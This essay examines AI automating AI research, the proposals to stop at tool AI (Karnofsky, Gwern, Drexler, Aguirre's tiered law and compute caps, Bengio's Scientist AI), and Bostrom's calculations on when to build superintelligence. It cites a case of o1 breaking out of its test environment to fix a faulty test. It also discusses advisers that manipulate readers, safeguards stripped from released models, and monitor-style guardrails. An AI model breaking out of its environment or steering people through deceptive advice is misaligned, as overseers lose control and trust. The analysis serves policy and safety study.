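That objection leaves out some of Anthropic's evidence. The company also compared Claude's choices about research with those of its human researchers. Models from 2025 did better than the researchers half the time, and in April 2026 a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, did better 64 per cent of the time. Anthropic also cites a test in which a model receives a published paper's code and data and has to reproduce its results. The success rate rose from roughly 20 per cent in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later.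 But reproducing a result is easier than finding a new one, and Anthropic ran the comparison of research choices itself, on its own models.

Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Technical workers in a broader METR survey estimated a gain of 1.4 to 2 times. People are poor judges of their own productivity. In a 2025 METR experiment, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, although the programmers believed they had worked faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but that is no reason to think people have become better at estimating their own speed.

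On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had an automated "research intern", a target it had set in autumn 2025. OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time in total than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that runs all night on an idea adds the same amount to the total whether or not the idea succeeds.

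OpenAI's figures on supervision are more informative. Over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning accounted for very little of what the agents wrote. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that overall progress probably won't keep up with its measures of activity. The company used an AI system to judge whether tasks had succeeded, so these figures depend partly on that system's accuracy. But a company keen to announce a milestone has little reason to exaggerate how often people had to intervene.

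### Tests outside the companies

Outsiders can rarely test AI on the work that goes into a leading model, but METR found a public substitute in the NanoGPT speedrun, where volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement took people about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, though it stressed that the figure was very uncertain.

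METR then gave six AI models the record-holding program from March 2026 and let them spend up to $10,000, enough for a speed-up of about 4 per cent if they used the money as effectively as people had. The models made only small contributions. They started after people had found the easy improvements, but researchers at a leading AI company are usually in the same position.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low branches. On this view, an agent's first results can be impressive but a poor guide to what it will find next, at least until a better model can reach higher branches.

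Cunningham and colleagues report that leading models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to speed up a program, but often fail at complex debugging. They also cite Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra, who studied four attempts to have AI do research by itself and found weaknesses in its judgement of what to try and in how it carried out the work. Speeding up a program suits AI because timing the program shows at once whether a change has worked, whereas testing a new model design may take weeks of expensive training.

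### Is progress accelerating?

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether the loop can now sustain its own acceleration, so that progress would keep speeding up even if companies added no more people or chips. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into one score. The efficiency of algorithms and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year, so they took r to be about 1. On past trends, tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 7 points to the index. For acceleration to sustain itself, those 7 points would have to roughly triple research effort too, which works out to an increase of about 15 per cent for each point.

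The economists then compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Anthropic released alongside Claude Code. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI made research four times as productive over that period, as Anthropic's staff estimated, the gain would be about 9 per cent per point (1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4). That is well short of 15 per cent, and the economists think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high.

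This result depends on how fast algorithms improve and how much AI raises productivity, and nobody has measured either well. The same paper mentions another estimate, that algorithms improve about tenfold a year when every stage of development is included. Using that figure makes r about 2 and cuts the threshold to about 7 per cent, which a 9 per cent gain would exceed. If AI had only doubled productivity, the top of the range in METR's survey, the gain would be about 4 per cent a point, below either threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point has been rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

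In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely to be close. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises his reasons. In OpenAI's data, AI automates only short pieces of research, each gain in capability should produce a smaller speed-up than the last, and faster progress will need exponentially more computing and money. He also sees no sign yet that progress is accelerating. In October Naam published a follow-up essay on the diminishing returns from running many agents in parallel. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion because each unit of progress has required more spending than the one before.

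Naam's point about diminishing returns is strong, but newer evidence counts against his claim that there is no acceleration. Later in 2026 METR used non-public data to report on Anthropic's internal progress. It found that progress at the company had sped up in late 2025, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. METR is independent of Anthropic, but it relied on the company's own index of capability. The writer Benjamin Todd had earlier judged, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, though probably not by enough to speed progress up greatly.

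METR and Cunningham and colleagues could both be right, because AI can make research faster without setting off a process that keeps accelerating. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. It concludes that progress can be rapid when the feedback is weak, and that improvements can start to compound before anyone sees an acceleration. A graph of benchmark scores therefore can't settle whether such a process has begun.

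In May 2026 Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of full automation of AI research by then at just under 30 per cent, roughly double its previous estimate. Even if Clark is right, automated researchers could still run short of chips or find new ideas increasingly hard to come by.

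### Could a limit apply to this use alone?

Some of the people running this research want limits on it. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. A ban on AI that writes code would be far too broad, because programmers everywhere now depend on it. A ban on AI that writes code for training neural networks would still be too broad, because it would cover work on AlphaFold, which is also a neural network. The same agent can repair both a hospital's booking system and a training run.

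A workable limit would have to cover what the few companies that train frontier models let agents do in-house. It could reserve certain decisions for people. OpenAI sorts research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running experiments, analysing and communicating. A rule could let agents write code and analyse results but require a person to choose the research direction and approve each large training run. OpenAI says its staff already do both, so the rule would change little there for now. But approval could become a formality, because companies will be tempted to check less as agents produce more work for each person to review.

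Ord lists other possible restrictions, including a limit on how much capability may increase each month and compulsory pauses when models reach certain levels of capability. A monthly limit would not restrict coding tools themselves, because it applies to any increase in capability, whatever the cause. But regulators would need a measure of capability that companies could not easily manipulate, and they would have to apply it to unreleased models.

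Limits on computing are easier to define, but OpenAI's experience shows that they have to cover a whole company. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI imposed extra security restrictions on its new model, Astra. In the following week, computing for Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in the training work that OpenAI analysed. Its researchers moved much of their work to other models, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. A legal limit on one model or type of model would probably have the same effect.

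Any of these rules would also need information that companies do not publish. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend running AI for their own research. They ask companies to disclose this, along with how fast their algorithms are improving and what share of technical advances comes from AI. OpenAI says the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Published totals would help, but an inspector would probably have to see the research itself to tell whether people were directing it or merely approving what the agents had chosen.

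## Stopping at tools: proposals from 2012 to 2025

A limit could also apply to the kind of AI people build for any purpose, not just to AI that does AI research. Since 2012, several writers have argued that developers should keep making AI more useful but stop short of general systems that act on their own. The idea began as an observation about how ordinary software works. By 2025 it had grown into a draft regulation with numerical limits, and a separate group had proposed a design for a powerful AI that would only explain and predict.

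### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky co-led GiveWell, a charity evaluator that people kept asking to assess the Singularity Institute. The institute was studying how to give a future superintelligent agent goals compatible with human welfare. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky put the chance of catastrophe above 90 per cent if anyone switched on such an agent, even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument for its safety. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them.

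Karnofsky thought developers could avoid this gamble by building tools. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. As he described it, an agent and a tool both start by calculating, from a set of data D, which action A would score highest on some measure P. An agent then carries out A, while a tool reports A, along with its likely consequences and the other options that scored well. Programmers can separate calculating an action from carrying it out in almost all existing software, so he expected they could do the same with very capable AI.

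Some people objected that a tool would have to act to gather data. Karnofsky replied that it could work with the data it had and recommend what else to collect. Others thought any AI able to improve itself would inevitably become an agent, but he saw no reason why engineers couldn't run a tool through a fixed number of improvements and end up with a better tool. The hardest objection was that someone would build an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals. He answered that anyone so reckless would also ignore the institute's safety theories, and that the right response was security measures to stop people launching unsafe agents, though he did not work out what those measures would be.

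Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that this short recipe left four hard problems unexplained: understanding what the user wants, predicting the results of actions, searching for good plans and explaining the chosen plan to the user. Even explaining a plan is difficult. Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its full reason was a search through billions of positions that nobody could read. If an AI recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that would cure cancer, its users would likewise be unable to read its full reasoning. They could take the answer on trust or ask the AI to pick plans and explanations that people understand.

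A program that only displays text can still do harm if it chooses its words for their effect on the reader and its measure of success is badly chosen. Yudkowsky took an example from a reader's comment, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease and the program scores its reports partly by whether they come true. The program answers that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, so the prediction was accurate, the disease is gone and the treatment cost nothing.

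Yudkowsky also doubted that advising people is the natural way for software to work. Computers reallocate memory without consulting the user, and a car's stability control acts before the driver could approve. Programmers involve a person when the person's judgement is worth the delay, which is often not the case.

The disease example shows only that one crude measure would be dangerous, and a developer could choose a better one. But it weakens Karnofsky's claim that a tool has no reason to mislead anyone because it has no goals of its own. Training can reward misleading answers whether or not a system has goals, and companies already train chat models partly on which answers people prefer.

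*Tools want to become agents* adds a simpler problem. Suppose a company asks a tool for the best plan the company can carry out with its own resources. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be better at the work than anyone on the staff, so the best plan may be to let the AI do it. The company can refuse, but then it must accept a plan that the tool rates as worse.

### Gwern's case that agents will win

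The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would replace tools because agents are worth more to their users and learn better.

The economic argument is that people want results more than advice. A traveller uses Google Maps to get somewhere, and would rather get there without driving. People also slow a process down, and the temptation to remove them grows as AI improves. If an AI takes 50 minutes to do a task and a person takes 10 minutes to check it, dropping the check makes the process 1.2 times as fast. If a new model does the task in 5 minutes, dropping the same check makes the process three times as fast.

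Gwern's best example is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of a program. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007 games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. Chess has a clear score and mistakes in it hurt no one, so people could give up control there more readily than in medicine. Gwern accepts that law and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change elsewhere, but he expects the pressure to give up control to remain.

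His argument about learning starts from the fact that an agent can always choose to only answer questions. The best agent should therefore be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough training to learn when acting helps. Often it will be better, because it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a metal melts somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and each test shows only whether a sample melts at one temperature. With randomly chosen temperatures, it takes roughly a thousand tests to find the melting point to within about a degree. Choosing each temperature after seeing the last result takes only ten, because each test can halve the remaining range. In general, the number of tests needed to reach an error of ε is proportional to 1/ε when temperatures are random and to log(1/ε) when they are chosen this way.

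This is an advantage, but many of the choices Gwern lists have no effect on the outside world. A network can choose which part of an image to examine closely, or which stored examples to train on next, and still be a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because a person decides what to do with its output. The argument is strongest for systems that learn by running programs, searching the web or performing experiments.

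### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Drexler (2019) agreed that AI could become superintelligent but denied that it had to be one powerful agent. He pictured a growing collection of services, each doing a limited job. Together they could eventually do any work people wanted, including developing new services. He called this "comprehensive AI services".

Drexler's main example is translation. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and engineering, but its job would still be to take in one text and produce another. Bostrom and others had argued that a capable agent with almost any long-term goal would try to preserve itself and acquire resources, because both help with most goals. Drexler replied that this reasoning does not apply to a system built to finish each job quickly with limited computing, because gathering power would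 waste effort and training would discourage it.

He explained recursive self-improvement in the same way. Separate services would find better algorithms, train new systems and test them, so AI technology could improve very quickly without any system rewriting itself. Developers could also stop a system's learning before release, so that people use the same version that testers examined. An agent that keeps changing itself may no longer match the tested version.

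Drexler expected people to build agents for particular tasks, and he did not propose banning them. He expected competition to push armies and traders to hand over decisions that depend on fast reactions. He thought there would be much less pressure to hand over strategic decisions, because the stakes are higher, speed matters less and people have time to judge the advice. He also listed risks in the world he described, including criminals using the AI services and someone using them to build a dangerous agent.

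His claim that general agents "offer no compelling value" is the weakest part of the case. The claim is plausible for a customer who wants a text translated or a bridge designed. But an owner who wants more money has an obvious use for an agent that finds its own ways to make it. So does a government that wants an advantage over a rival but doesn't know where to find one.

### How the predictions have fared

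AI companies have mostly moved in the direction that Gwern predicted. Aguirre noted in March 2025 that they were already calling 2025 the year of the agent, and that OpenAI had released Deep Research, which does multi-step internet research without supervision. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the same explanation as Gwern, that users want agents and selling them makes business sense. According to the companies' own figures, by 2026 AI was writing most of Anthropic's code, and agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for more hours than people worked.

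The evidence on learning is more mixed. Language models' breadth comes from predicting existing text, the passive kind of training that Gwern expected to fall behind, but much of their skill at planning comes from later practice on long tasks. AlphaFold led its field without taking any actions. So acting has helped most where the job has many steps, and very little where a large archive of correct answers already existed.

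So far, Drexler has been right that people would keep the strategic decisions. OpenAI says its staff still set research priorities and often have to step in when agents take on longer tasks. But this may be because the agents are not yet reliable enough, in which case it will change as they improve. Drexler was wrong to expect a separate specialised system behind each service, since companies now adapt one general model to thousands of jobs. By 2023 he thought language models had made general agents easier to build than he had expected, and that people would probably build them even though they had less need to.

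Companies are therefore unlikely to choose to stop at tools. Anyone who wants them to stop has to work out the security measures that Karnofsky did not specify.

### Aguirre's tiers

Aguirre bases his proposed law on three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. The law would allow systems that are strong in any one of these and, with more supervision, systems that are strong in any two. He calls a system that is strong in all three "full AGI", and nobody could release one without safety guarantees that no developer can currently give. The law would ban superintelligence until countries agreed otherwise.

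He gives each property a test. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out complex, multi-step real-world tasks with little human supervision, or if someone could easily make it do so. Self-driving cars and financial trading bots meet this test, but GPT-4 does not. Strong generality means a system does many things its developers never specifically trained it for and can learn new ones. GPT-4 has it, but AlphaFold and self-driving cars do not. Strong intelligence means matching human experts at whatever the system does best, or across a broad range of tasks if the system is general. AlphaFold and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 meet this test, but GPT-4 does not.

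The number of strong properties a system has determines what its developer must do. Several tiers require a safety case, which is a documented argument that the system's risks are acceptably low.

| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
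| 3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, and an off switch that nobody can remove |
| 4 | Over either computing limit | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Setting up an agency to run this would take years, so Aguirre wants legislatures to change liability law first. Normally someone harmed by a product like this has to show that the maker was at fault. For a system with all three properties, liability would be strict, so the companies responsible would pay for harm even if they had not been careless. It would also be joint and several, so everyone in the chain of development would be liable and have to settle among themselves who owed what. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence and could face criminal charges in the worst cases. Judges could order a company to stop dangerous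 work before any harm occurred.

A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was small, weak, narrow, passive or provably safe. This is meant to make safer designs cheaper to insure and sell, so that companies have a financial reason to build a narrow or passive system when one is enough for the task.

### Sorting three systems

A protein predictor like AlphaFold belongs in tier 1 because it is expert at one task but neither general nor autonomous, so its developers could train it without asking anyone. Aguirre adds that training it took about a hundred-thousandth of the computing used to train GPT-4. He would make exceptions for a few dangerous subjects. For example, he would put an expert system for virology in a higher tier even if it were narrow and passive.

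A coding assistant is much harder to place. One built on GPT-4 in 2023, which suggested a few lines at a time, would also be in tier 1, because it was general but neither expert nor autonomous. One built on o3 would also be expert, which puts it in tier 2. But a system meets the test for autonomy if someone could easily make it autonomous, and a programmer can turn such a model into an agent in an afternoon. If that counts as easy, the assistant belongs in tier 3 even when the company sells it only to suggest code.

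An autonomous research agent, which reads papers, chooses experiments and runs them, has all three properties and is in tier 3. It would move to tier 4 if its model had used too much computing. The agent might use AlphaFold to predict a structure, but AlphaFold would stay in tier 1, and the law would apply to the agent because it decides what to do with the prediction.

The tests don't always give sensible results. Aguirre rates MuZero, a game-playing program, as strong in both generality and intelligence, so a developer would need a safety case and independent audits to release it. It would face stricter rules than AlphaFold because its training method is general, even though each trained copy could play only one game.

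The coding assistant matters more, because it represents most of what AI companies now sell. Karnofsky relied on programmers being able to separate the step that calculates from the step that acts, but this separation also lets any user add the acting step to a system that lacks it. Aguirre admits that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that people cannot easily turn into an agent. He suggests training models to be poor at planning ahead, or to avoid questions about what to do. He would also restrict the public release of powerful models, since anyone who has a copy can remove its safeguards.

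Some of the change may happen without any user intending it. *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that training a model to be more effective also tends to make it more driven, and cites a case in which OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for this and cut the model off, but nobody can do that for a model that people can download. A law that limited only autonomy would therefore be very easy to evade, which is why the proposal also limits how capable any model can become.

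### The limits on computing

Aguirre would cap the total computation behind anything an AI produces at 10^27 FLOP, and its running speed at 10^20 FLOP a second. Developers would have to report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP a second. Computation is only a rough guide to capability, but inspectors can measure it, and very few companies make the specialised chips.

Besides the final training run, the total includes every other computation that could have affected the output, such as preparing data, fine-tuning and training any other model that supplied material. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model. Some of the training text came from an older model, which took 2 × 10^26 to train and another 10^26 to write the text. Reinforcement learning adds 10^26, bringing the total to 9 × 10^26, just under the cap. If the company then uses this model to write training data for a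 successor and uses 5 × 10^26 to train that successor, the successor's total is at least 1.4 × 10^27, which the law forbids. A large model's total also counts toward that of any small model trained to copy it. Companies could not stay under the cap by dividing the work among a series of models, so the rule directly limits recursive self-improvement.

However, the count stops where a person has significantly changed the material. It also leaves out trial models that people have examined and rejected. Both exceptions are reasonable, because otherwise nearly everything on the internet would carry a count from an earlier AI. But a company could pay staff to lightly edit millions of AI-written pages and claim that the count should start again. The exception for human changes would need a much more exact definition than Aguirre gives.

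The limit on speed is meant to stop an AI from thinking so much faster than people that they cannot keep up. How strict it would be depends on the model. Aguirre estimates that GPT-4 needed about 3 × 10^15 FLOP a second to keep pace with human thought, so a system at the limit could run about 30,000 copies of it at that speed. But o3 reasons at length before it answers, and on one set of puzzles it would have needed roughly 10^20 FLOP a second, the entire limit, to work as fast as a person.

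Much of the enforcement would happen inside the chips. Each chip can hold a secret cryptographic key for signing messages. A regulator could check a chip's location by timing its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip whose reply arrives within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away. Chips could also connect only to others on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster, or stop working unless someone regularly renewed their licence. Aguirre says that the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version. The United States would begin by asking companies to halt any training run that might exceed the cap, then negotiate with China and others over an international agency.

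These limits would weaken with time, as Aguirre acknowledges. He cites a study that found the computing needed for a given performance at recognising images fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If language models improved at the same rate, a model that needs 10^28 FLOP today would fit under the cap in about two and a half years. To keep the same capability out of reach, regulators would have to lower the cap by 60 per cent every year. After three years it would be about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is within the range that leading models used in early 2025. As chips became cheaper, the rules would also eventually have to cover small clusters and perhaps single processors.

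He answers that the international agency could lower the limit as methods improve, and that even a temporary cap would allow time to develop something better. That is a fair defence of the cap as a delay, but not as a lasting barrier. The delay also depends on when the cap starts. No model had reached 10^27 FLOP when Aguirre proposed the cap. If better chips and higher spending multiply the compute used in training runs by about 3.75 a year, as the growth figures from Genewein and colleagues imply, a company that used 10^26 FLOP in March 2025 would reach the cap around the end of 2026. A government that adopted the same cap now would probably be stopping work already under way, and the companies affected would resist much harder than in 2025.

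For the longer term, Aguirre hopes for systems with proven limits. Engineers would estimate the probability of a failure and justify the estimate, as they do for aircraft. They might prove some properties mathematically, such as that a person can always shut a program down. Such proofs are possible today for simple properties of short programs, and he expects AI to help extend them to longer ones.

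### Bengio's Scientist AI

In February 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a design for "Scientist AI", a system that would observe, explain and answer questions. It could be very intelligent but would have no goals to pursue in the world and almost no means of acting on it.

The design has two parts. One produces theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with a probability. It does not rely on the single best theory, but weighs the answer from each theory by how likely that theory is to be true:

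P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose a laboratory asks whether releasing a modified microbe would do serious harm. One theory, which is 90 per cent likely to be right, puts the chance of harm at 1 per cent. A rival theory, which is 10 per cent likely to be right, puts it at 50 per cent. A system that used only the leading theory would report 1 per cent, while Scientist AI would report 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50, or 5.9 per cent, which might well be enough to stop the release.

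An ordinary language model learns to produce what a person would write, including flattery and lies. Scientist AI would treat a written statement as evidence and try to explain why someone wrote it. Someone might claim that a drug is safe because it is, or because they are selling it.

Bengio and his colleagues suggest using the system to speed up research and to study whether people could ever build superintelligence safely. They would also use it as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause harm, and software would block the action if that chance exceeded a set threshold. This last use does not depend on the whole industry stopping at tools, because it is meant for a world where companies go on building agents.

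Their proposal was a research plan and did not report a working system. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, with about $30 million to develop the proposed system. Only small parts of it existed by then. His group had trained neural networks to propose candidates, such as useful molecules, in proportion to how probable or promising they were. There are far more possible theories about the world, too many for any computer to list, so a neural network would have to approximate the sum over them. The guardrail would be only as good as that approximation, and a very capable agent's dangerous actions might be the ones least like anything in the training data.

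Scientist AI could also become part of an agent. A user could ask which of a thousand actions would be most likely to achieve a goal, have another program carry out the top answer, and then ask again. The trustworthy probabilities that make the system a good guardrail would also make it a good planner. Its developers could refuse such questions or keep the system on their own computers, but those are restrictions on access, which other tools need too.

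### When advice becomes control

Even if nobody turns a tool into an agent, people may follow its advice so closely that the difference between the two hardly matters. Google Maps only displays routes, but so many drivers follow them that it changes traffic across whole cities. Gwern argues that people check a tool less as they trust it more, and gradually lose the skill to check it. A tool's summary might also leave out the one drawback its reader would have cared about.

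Drexler replied that developers can optimise advice without optimising whether people accept it. Suppose a hospital trains an AI medical adviser by rewarding it when patients recover. The adviser can improve its score by recommending better treatments, but also by exaggerating the danger of refusing them. If the hospital instead rewards it for accurately forecasting what would happen if the patient took each treatment, frightening the patient would not improve its score. Scientist AI relies on a similar separation, because its training would reward it for being right about the world and never for what its readers do.

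This is a good answer to deliberate steering, but it gives less protection against a mistake nobody can notice. Doctors can compare forecasts of recovery with what happened to their patients. There is no comparable record for a plan to reorganise an economy over thirty years, and by the time the forecast failed it would be too late to choose another plan. Several advisers built by separate teams could check one another, which Drexler counts among the advantages of having many services. But he also warns that competition may favour systems whose messages people find appealing. Customers choosing between two advisers usually know which they prefer long before they can check whose advice was right.

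## Is there a duty to build superintelligence, or to wait? Bostrom's calculations

If superintelligence could cure most diseases, any rule that keeps it out of reach does moral harm, because people would go on dying of those diseases in the meantime. Nick Bostrom has twice tried to weigh the harm of delay against the risk of disaster. In 2003 he counted everyone who might ever live, and concluded that safety matters far more than speed. In 2026 he counted only people alive now, and found that they could often expect longer lives if superintelligence arrived soon, even if there were a high risk that it would kill them.

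### Counting everyone who might ever live

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) starts by estimating what humanity loses by developing slowly. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10^13 stars. Bostrom cites an estimate that advanced technology could draw 10^42 computer operations a second from each star, and he takes 10^17 operations a second as enough to simulate a human brain. The supercluster could therefore support 10^38 simulated people at any one time. If each lives for a century, every century's delay in settling the supercluster loses 10^38 potential lives, or roughly 10^29 a second. He also gives a figure for readers who doubt that a computer could contain a person. With ten billion biological humans around each star, each second's delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

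Bostrom concluded that safety should come before speed, even though these numbers seem to favour the fastest possible progress, because a delay loses only a small part of the future and extinction loses all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity could flourish for one billion, raising the chance of getting there by one percentage point would be worth 1 per cent of that time, or ten million years. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of ten million years, and no realistic policy would delay technology by more than decades. The number of lives lost per second does not affect this comparison, because it multiplies both sides.

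The calculation assumes total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, no matter who has it or when. Bostrom thinks many other views lead to the same conclusion if they give real weight to the number of good lives and do not discount the distant future too heavily.

Bostrom was not advising anyone to wait ten million years. That figure assumes humanity survives the wait, during which people face nuclear war, engineered diseases and other threats. Suppose those threats carry a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, and a safe superintelligence would end them. Waiting another year then makes sense only if it lowers the risk from superintelligence by at least about 0.1 percentage points. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) similarly compares the risks that build up during a delay with the one-off risk of launching the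 system. Binder stresses that any estimate is very speculative, but was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. So even a person who counts every future generation could favour building superintelligence once further safety work achieved little.

### Counting only people alive now

On a person-affecting view, an action matters only through its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. So extinction is bad because it cuts existing lives short, and the absence of later generations harms nobody. Bostrom saw in 2003 that someone with this view would have to care about speed, since people alive today can benefit only if they live long enough. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) calculates how much speed would be worth to them.

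Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day, so deciding against superintelligence does not keep anyone safe for long. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation that might kill them at once, though the disease will eventually kill them without it. He prefers this to other writers' comparison with Russian roulette, because a person who refuses to play roulette walks away unharmed.

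His simplest model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

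(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. This startling threshold comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If the new medicine added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

### What a year's delay costs

People could also launch later, after more safety work. About 170,000 people die each day, which adds up to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.7 per cent of the world's population. Suppose a successful superintelligence would save everyone still alive, a failed one would kill everyone, and the risk of failure today is 20 per cent. Launching now would save 80 people in every hundred on average. After a year's delay, 99.3 of the hundred would still be alive, so the chance of success would have to rise to 80 ÷ 99.3, or about 80.6 per cent, to save the same number.

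The delay therefore benefits existing people if it cuts the risk by at least about 0.6 percentage points. This threshold is a little below 0.7 because one in five of the people who die during the wait would have died in the catastrophe anyway. When the risk of catastrophe is small, the threshold is almost exactly 0.7.

Bostrom's equations give a general rule. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ the rate after a success, and P the current risk of catastrophe. If every year of life counts equally, waiting helps as long as the risk falls each year by more than

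m₀(1 − P) − m₁

Bostrom sets the annual death rate, m₀, at 2.5 per cent because a constant rate at that level gives people an average of 40 more years of life. But real death rates are low for most people and rise steeply in old age, so the share of people who will die next year is less than a third of that. His model therefore overstates how many people would die during a short delay. When the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth of its value each year, he finds that the best wait is about eight months. Using 0.7 per cent, which is closer to the current death rate, in the same formula gives about twelve years. The right answer lies between the two, because the death rate among people alive today will climb as they age.

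### The assumptions that move the result

Bostrom adds several complications to the model one at a time. The table shows the best waiting time for three combinations of starting risk and safety progress, all using his death rate of 2.5 per cent. If the starting risk is 50 per cent, cutting it by a tenth over a year leaves 45 per cent, and cutting it by a hundredth leaves 49.5 per cent.

| Assumption | Risk 20%, falling by a tenth a year | Risk 50%, falling by a tenth a year | Risk 50%, falling by a hundredth a year |
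|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | No wait |
| Later years count less, by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| The same, and life after success is twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years | No wait |
| The same, and each extra year of life adds less value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

In the last column, the best wait ranges from zero to 29 years, depending on how much people value the distant part of their lives, which reasonable people disagree about. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, which suggests that most people value the years they already expect more than the extra ones.

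The speed of safety research matters at least as much, and nobody knows what it will be. In the model, the best wait is longest when research moves at an intermediate speed. Very fast research soon makes the system safe, while very slow research makes waiting so ineffective that an early launch is usually better, unless the starting risk is extreme.

Bostrom also considers a case in which safety research progresses unevenly. He expects it to speed up once a finished system exists, because researchers can then test the system and use it in their work. In his example, risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months, then 25 per cent for a year, and more slowly after that. At these rates, the best plan is often to reach a finished system quickly and then pause for between a few months and a few years before putting it to full use. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".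 But he chose the rates for illustration, and without the early burst of progress during the pause there is much less reason to hurry towards it. The plan also needs a developer with enough of a lead to pause, and he admits that any company's lead over its rivals is now only a few months.

In another version, researchers test the finished system as they improve it, and its chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 20 per cent risk would pass four times out of five. Researchers would identify a very dangerous system fairly quickly but could hardly distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. Bostrom adds that testing is useful only if the people in charge are willing to wait after a bad result.

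The best date also varies from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old can wait for a safer system, but someone who is 85 or terminally ill probably cannot. People with hard lives also have less to lose, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would tend to favour an earlier date. One reply is that a person who reaches seventy has had a full life and further years matter less. Bostrom thinks extra years seem unattractive in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which the new medicine could relieve. He notes that even now, in one study, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

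### Can a dangerous cure save anyone?

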